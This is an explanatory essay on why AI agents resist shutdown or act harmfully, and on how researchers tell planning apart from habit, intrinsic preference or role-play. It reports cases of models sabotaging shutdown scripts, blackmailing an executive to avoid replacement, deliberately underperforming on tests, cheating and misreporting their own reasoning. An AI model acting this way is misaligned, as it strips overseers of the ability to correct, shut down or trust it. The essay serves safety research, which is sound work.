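An agent may not divide neatly into a goal, a prediction and a link. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, describes a clean agent as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". If someone changed the goal in the slot, the same engine would pursue the new one just as well. In a messy agent, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to say which parts are goals, means, beliefs or skills.

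Carlsmith gives the example of two people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the money to donate to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work. Even if they are equally capable in general, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him handle the animals more gently. Bob can't direct all his abilities at a task that conflicts with his values.

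Carlsmith thinks humans fall between the two extremes and that even very advanced AI systems may too. An agent that must perform well in many different environments benefits from explicit reasoning about means, but heuristics work better when it must act quickly in a few familiar ones. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would lead to bad trades in a cryptocurrency market.

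Messiness is a serious problem for some of the tests. Schulz and Scheuber note that researchers can silence the path from cue to response only if they can separate it from the agent's goal-directed parts. Editing a messy agent's goal might also damage its skills, and it could then stop resisting shutdown because it had become less capable. Researchers would need to check that it still performs well on unrelated tasks.

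Making power useless causes fewer difficulties because it changes the environment, not the agent. Researchers can see whether the agent stops seeking power without having to find a goal slot. The result may be intermediate. For example, the agent may stop in most cases but continue when the notice contains the word "shutdown". That result describes a messy agent more accurately than a single label such as "reasoned" or "habitual".

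Carlsmith also argues that a tangled mind can still seek power, as humans do. He is less sure that such a mind could scheme, which means behaving well during training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A schemer's good behavior must depend on calculating that it will help the model gain power, and the schemer must be ready to stop when it no longer does. This may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness, which could come largely from good habits.

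### Why a dangerous habit is still a habit

A habit can do as much damage as a plan. If an agent disables a monitoring system, the people who relied on it lose it whether or not the agent predicted a benefit. A habit is worse in one respect, because the agent may keep disabling monitoring when it has nothing to gain.

The distinction affects which remedy will work. If an agent plans to stay on to finish its work, guaranteeing that someone else will finish it removes the motive. Blocking the scheduler may not help, because the agent can look for another way to stay on. If the agent uses the scheduler out of habit, the guarantee will have no effect, but blocking the scheduler may be enough. If the agent values staying on for its own sake, the guarantee will fail, and the agent may also find a way around the block.

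The explanations also imply different risks as an agent becomes more capable. Better predictions and new tools give a planner more ways to gain power, including ways nobody tested. These improvements don't by themselves make a fixed habit produce new strategies, though the habit becomes more dangerous if its cues appear where the agent has wider access.

### How reasoning can harden into habit

An agent may also plan how to get power without working out why it is useful. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum* proposes that people simulate as many steps ahead as they can afford and then rely on a stored estimate of what comes after. The value of a choice is

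r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k + (stored value of the situation after step k),

where r₁ to r_k are the rewards the person predicts for the first k steps.

Suppose an agent looks three steps ahead and has learned to place a high value on any situation where it is still running. If a second server will take over its analysis at step two, the agent can predict that the analysis will be finished and that it has no need to stay on. If the server takes over at step five, the agent doesn't foresee this and postpones its shutdown because of the learned value. It can even do so by an unfamiliar method, because it only has to look a few steps ahead to see that the method will keep it running.

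This agent could easily be mistaken for one that values staying on for its own sake. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the agent more time or making the second server take over sooner. The agent with the stored value should then stop postponing the shutdown, while one that values staying on should keep postponing it.

Stored values and responses can come from earlier planning. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain's planning system might help train its habit system, which would then store the actions the planner selected and repeat them without planning again. The chess network similarly learns to reproduce the results of a search. An AI agent might at first reason that it must stay on to finish its tasks, earn rewards for acting on that reasoning, and eventually resist shutdown without it.

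Long training can make behavior habitual in rats. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes experiments, beginning with one by Adams, in which rats responded to devaluation after moderate training but not after extended training. The evidence in humans is much weaker. One well-known experiment, discussed by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, found more habitual responding after three days of training than after one, but three later studies failed to reproduce the result. Researchers therefore can't assume that more training will turn an AI agent's reasoning into habit.

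Researchers could test whether the response has hardened into a habit by saving copies of the agent throughout training and offering each copy the second server. If the early copies leave the notice alone and the later ones postpone the shutdown despite still knowing what the second server does, the response has probably hardened. Testing only the finished agent would reveal the habit but not the reasoning that produced it. The agent may still be capable of that reasoning, and could use it to find another way to stay on if someone blocked the scheduler.

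## What is known about the causes of shutdown resistance and similar behavior

Real language models have interfered with their own shutdown, much like the imagined server agent. Researchers have looked for the cause mainly by changing the models' prompts, and only a few have read or edited activations.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Palisade gave models simple math problems and, partway through, a notice that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when the prompt included the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed the shutdown in every run with that instruction.

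When Palisade asked the models why they had resisted, they often answered that they had needed to finish the problems. To test for a survival motive, Palisade added a warning that this was the only copy of the model and that it would "never run again". All the models tested then resisted substantially more often. A model that values staying on for its own sake would do this, but so would a model playing the role of a computer trying to survive, and Palisade thinks the models probably recognized the warning as fiction.

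### Clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, built a similar test at Google DeepMind. They suspected that the model's instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown conflicted, and that it was unclear which took priority. In their test, requesting the next problem triggers the shutdown. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro made that request immediately after the notice, in 1,000 runs of each version.

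| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 93 percent in the first row is how often Gemini failed to comply, not how often it sabotaged the shutdown. The researchers counted any action other than complying as a failure, including submitting the answers early or saving them. In the second version, however, some of the failures were attempts to disable or rename the shutdown script.

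The clearest instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. With zero cases in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a larger sample or a modified test might show some resistance.

Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply with the simple instruction, it wrote that it had to finish the task or save its progress. In 33 percent of the failures without an instruction and 89 percent of the much rarer failures with one, it also wrote that the shutdown might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it anyway.

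The last row of the table is better evidence about motive than the others. After finishing the problems, the model did not resist shutdown. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, and a habit triggered by shutdown messages should still have appeared. But shutting down had also become the model's only remaining task, so a strong tendency to obey could have outweighed a weak preference for staying on.

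In Palisade's own tests, by contrast, clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". OpenAI's reasoning models often resisted even when the prompt gave this instruction priority over all others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found Palisade's wording less effective in their test than their own, which also told the model to keep requesting problems.

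The two teams largely agree about what drives the resistance. A Palisade researcher later wrote that it comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never attributed it to a general survival motive. The researcher added that the wording that worked for Rajamanoharan and Nanda doesn't eliminate resistance in every model. Someone who searches long enough can also find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so finding one reveals little about what causes the behavior.

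### What a change of prompt can show

A simple model shows why clearer instructions can't identify the motive. Suppose a model resists with probability

P(resist) = σ(m − k),

where m is its tendency to resist, k is the weight it gives to the instruction not to, and σ is the logistic function. If m is 2.6, then values of 0, 4.3 and 10 for k produce compliance rates of about 7, 85 and 99.9 percent, close to the first three rows of Gemini's results.

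The tendency to resist, m, could come from a prediction that staying on will help finish the problems, a value placed on staying on, a habit or a role. These invented numbers fit all four explanations equally well. Making the instructions clearer raises k, the tendency to obey, which shows how strong m is relative to k but not what m consists of. To find that out, researchers need a change that would affect m under one explanation but not another.

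A reader of Palisade's report suspected that reasoning models act as if a hidden grader were scoring them because they were trained on problems with automatically checked answers. The reader therefore wrote prompts telling the model that it would earn points for finishing the user's task, but that once a shutdown notice arrived, it could earn points only if the shutdown went ahead. Adding a warning like Palisade's "never run again" to the best of these prompts didn't appreciably increase resistance.

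One experimenter concluded that a learned drive to complete tasks explains shutdown resistance better than a survival instinct does. The experimenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models tested, so the results for those two are less reliable. The experiment also can't show whether the models predict that a shutdown would lower their score or have just learned to get past obstacles.

Researchers disagree about how worrying shutdown resistance is, even if it does come from a prediction about the task. One critic of Rajamanoharan and Nanda argues that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following exactly the logic of instrumental convergence. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning in one case, but the model could still use the same reasoning to take other harmful actions that the prompt doesn't mention.

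One of the researchers replies that a goal the model takes from its prompt is less dangerous than one it carries from task to task, because the operator can add constraints to the prompt. The critic thinks this difference matters little, since staying on would be useful for almost any goal a prompt could set. Both accept that the model may reason that staying on would help it complete its task, but neither has evidence of this from the model's internals.

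### Removing the reason to stay on

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested models in scenarios where a model reading a company's email learns that the company is about to replace it and that an executive is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the executive. In one version, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal, and the emails said that its replacement had the same goals.

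Most models still blackmailed the executive when told that their replacement shared their goals, according to a passage a commenter quotes under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. This seems to count against the instrumental explanation, because the replacement would serve the same ends. But some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's goals, so they may still have expected their removal to do harm. Others hardly considered the replacement, or wrote "Self-preservation is critical". The Anthropic team suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up. None of the four explanations can be ruled out for all the models. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehavior in the original blackmail tests, so the result may not apply to its newer models.

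Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied what the model stood to lose. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harmful acts was more severe. From many such answers they gave each goal an importance score G and each act a severity score H. They then made the model choose between performing a harmful act to preserve a goal and refusing at the cost of losing it. In simplified form, the log odds of choosing harm were

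log odds ≈ a + b·G − c·H,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the answers. This formula explained more than half of the variation in choices left out of the fit.

These choices don't look like a simple habit, because a fixed response to the threat of losing a goal wouldn't depend on the goal's importance. But the prompt described what each option would lead to, so the model didn't need to predict anything. It could have used a learned rule to compare how bad the two descriptions sounded. The study analyzed only the model's outputs, which can't show whether the model used such a rule or reasoned about consequences.

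They also separate two reasons why harmful acts may be rare:

P(harm) = P(the model decides) × P(harm, if it decides).

Suppose a model blackmails someone in ten of 100 runs, refuses in ten and does something else in the other 80. Its blackmail rate is 10 percent, but it chose blackmail in half of the runs where it made a decision. In Jaipersaud and Creager's simulated mailbox, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision. An experiment that lowers a blackmail rate may therefore have made the model reach a decision less often without changing its preferences.

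Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found that more reasoning went with weaker self-preservation in the models they compared. The reverse might be expected if models work out that staying on is useful. The researchers asked models to judge software upgrades, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, and counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

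| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.6% | 41.6% |

The bias also shrank when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model, and grew when it described a competitor. Habit or role-playing fits these results better than calculation does. Role-playing is especially plausible because the prompt assigns the model a side, and a model that argued for whichever side it was given would produce the same pattern. Shutdown resistance may have a different cause. Palisade found that more reasoning didn't noticeably change the rate of sabotage in most models, but more than doubled it in o4-mini.

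### Telling intent from confusion

A harmful act may also come from a misunderstanding. *Model Incrimination* presents six test environments in which models behave in concerning ways, so researchers can practice finding out whether bad intent is the cause. The related post *Why did my model do that* examines one such behavior: o3 and DeepSeek-R1 deliberately doing badly on an arithmetic test.

In this test, the models find documentation stating that the developers won't deploy a model that scores above 50 percent and will instead remove its knowledge of arithmetic. A model might answer wrongly in order to be deployed. But it might also do so because it takes the documentation as a hint that the user wants a low score, especially as the prompt includes the sentence "We want to see whether you can be deployed".

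The researchers tried to remove this confusion without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they added a note to the project's change log saying that the developers had removed the rule from the documents models can see, but it still applied. The models could now tell that nobody had meant to give them a hint, while the consequences of a high score stayed the same. In another version, the researchers deleted the sentence about deployment, made the documentation longer and marked the rule as a comment for developers. Either version stopped o3 from underperforming. The researchers had designed both for R1 and did not adjust them for o3.

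A co-author of an earlier study of o3 objected that confusion can't explain all of its behavior. In that study, which varied the stated consequences of a high score, o3 often did significantly worse when a high score would lead to lost knowledge or no deployment, but not when the consequences were unrelated. The post's authors replied that the prompt's sentence about deployment could explain this difference, because only lost knowledge and no deployment conflicted with it. The critic then produced results from prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs per condition, and they showed the same pattern in many cases. The authors accepted that these results answered their objection.

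The remaining disagreement is about degree. The critic claims only that some of o3's underperformance comes from a goal of being deployed or keeping its abilities, while the authors doubt that the evidence for this is strong. They are confident that confusion explains R1's behavior, partly because they could read its full reasoning. The critic suspects that the right edits would stop even a model deliberately trained to underperform from doing so. Researchers could check this by making the same edits for such a model. If it also stopped underperforming, the edits couldn't be used to rule out intent.

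### Why written reasoning can't settle the matter

A model's written reasoning may omit or misstate what drove its behavior. After sabotaging a shutdown, one model in Palisade's tests wrote that it had "followed the developer instructions to override shutdown", although it had been told to do the opposite. The critic of the arithmetic experiment says that o3's reasoning usually contains several conflicting explanations.

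Training may also change what a model writes more than what it does. Migliarini and colleagues warn that safety training can teach models to deny any self-preservation motive while still acting to preserve themselves. Anyone who judged such a model only by what it writes would overestimate how much its behavior had improved.

A model that resists shutdown without writing out its reasoning has not necessarily acted from habit. Recent models can solve hard mathematics problems without writing out the steps, so a model could also work out that staying on serves its goal and write nothing about it. Similarly, some models choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it.

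The method that translates activations into English, which found one of those planned rhymes, can reveal some of what a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to detect that a model had recognized a test without writing that it had. They also gave the translations to an AI agent investigating a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The agent found the root cause more effectively than agents without these translations. The investigators could check its answer because the cause was known, but nobody knows the cause of o3's shutdown resistance.

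In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behavior from language models and tested explanations for it by editing the prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

### Steering the behavior from inside

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes the best-known experiment linking a model's internal representations to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened the "desperate" representation and suppressed the "calm" one, the rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from 22 to 72 percent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

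These representations affect whether the model blackmails someone, but the experiment doesn't rule out any of the four explanations. Desperation might make replacement seem worse for the model's goal, or worse in itself. It might strengthen a learned response to threats. It might also make the model write like a desperate fictional character, who would often do reckless things. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the team probably found the model's concepts of emotions rather than states that work as emotions do in people, which would fit the last explanation well.

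Researchers could narrow this down by steering the model toward desperation in Lynch and colleagues' version of the scenario, in which the replacement shares the model's goals. If the model believed that the goals were shared and the steering no longer increased blackmail, the effect would probably depend on the threat to the model's goal.

Developers have used the same representations in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. One 2026 system card describes a "desperation" signal that rose before a model cheated on a task and fell once it had found a shortcut. The signal might help cause the cheating, or it might only reflect how badly the task was going. For destructive actions, however, representations of positive emotions increased the behavior and those of negative emotions suppressed it, so distress does not explain harmful behavior in general, even within one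 model.

In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) steered how much models trust what they read. They wrote 2,000 everyday conversations, each with two helpful replies, only one of which relied on a user's claim that the model couldn't verify. From these they learned a direction in the activations of six open models, which they used to steer the models toward distrust in blackmail and similar scenarios. The average rate of harmful actions fell in all six models, and with the strongest steering it was below 6 percent in every model except Qwen3.5-27B.

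A model that treats the emails as unreliable may not treat the plan to replace it as real. That would remove its reason to act without showing whether its resistance serves its goal or its own survival. The strongest push also made some models worse at harmless tasks, so general caution may explain part of the drop.

Pushing the models toward trust made them leak more confidential documents but didn't increase blackmail overall. Lasnier and colleagues point out that an outsider asks for the documents in the leaking scenario, while nobody asks the model to blackmail anyone, and they conclude that trust mainly affects whether models do what others ask. Leaking and blackmail may therefore have different causes, although both occur in scenarios where the company threatens the model.

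The most direct attempt to steer shutdown decisions used a very small model. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) had the model choose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts its shutdown. He calculated which change in one layer's activations would most increase the model's score for KEEP relative to STOP, then shifted the activations in the opposite direction. The method tried up to five strengths and used the smallest that switched the answer to STOP without making both answers much less likely.

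Among 96 new shutdown scenarios, each shown with the answers in both orders, the steering method changed the answer in only two, and each time in one of the two orders. It changed no decisions in the 96 unrelated scenarios. Davaripour says that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive. Successful steering wouldn't demonstrate one either, because he derived the steering direction from the two answers. Steering in that direction can change the answer whether the original answer comes from a prediction, a habit or a preference for one of the answer labels.

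Palisade Research announced in *Help keep AI under human control* that it plans to use activation steering to study the motives of open models, because behavioral experiments mostly show only that a model can act in a certain way. No study has yet traced the full chain from a model's goal, through a predicted consequence of shutdown or replacement, to a harmful act.
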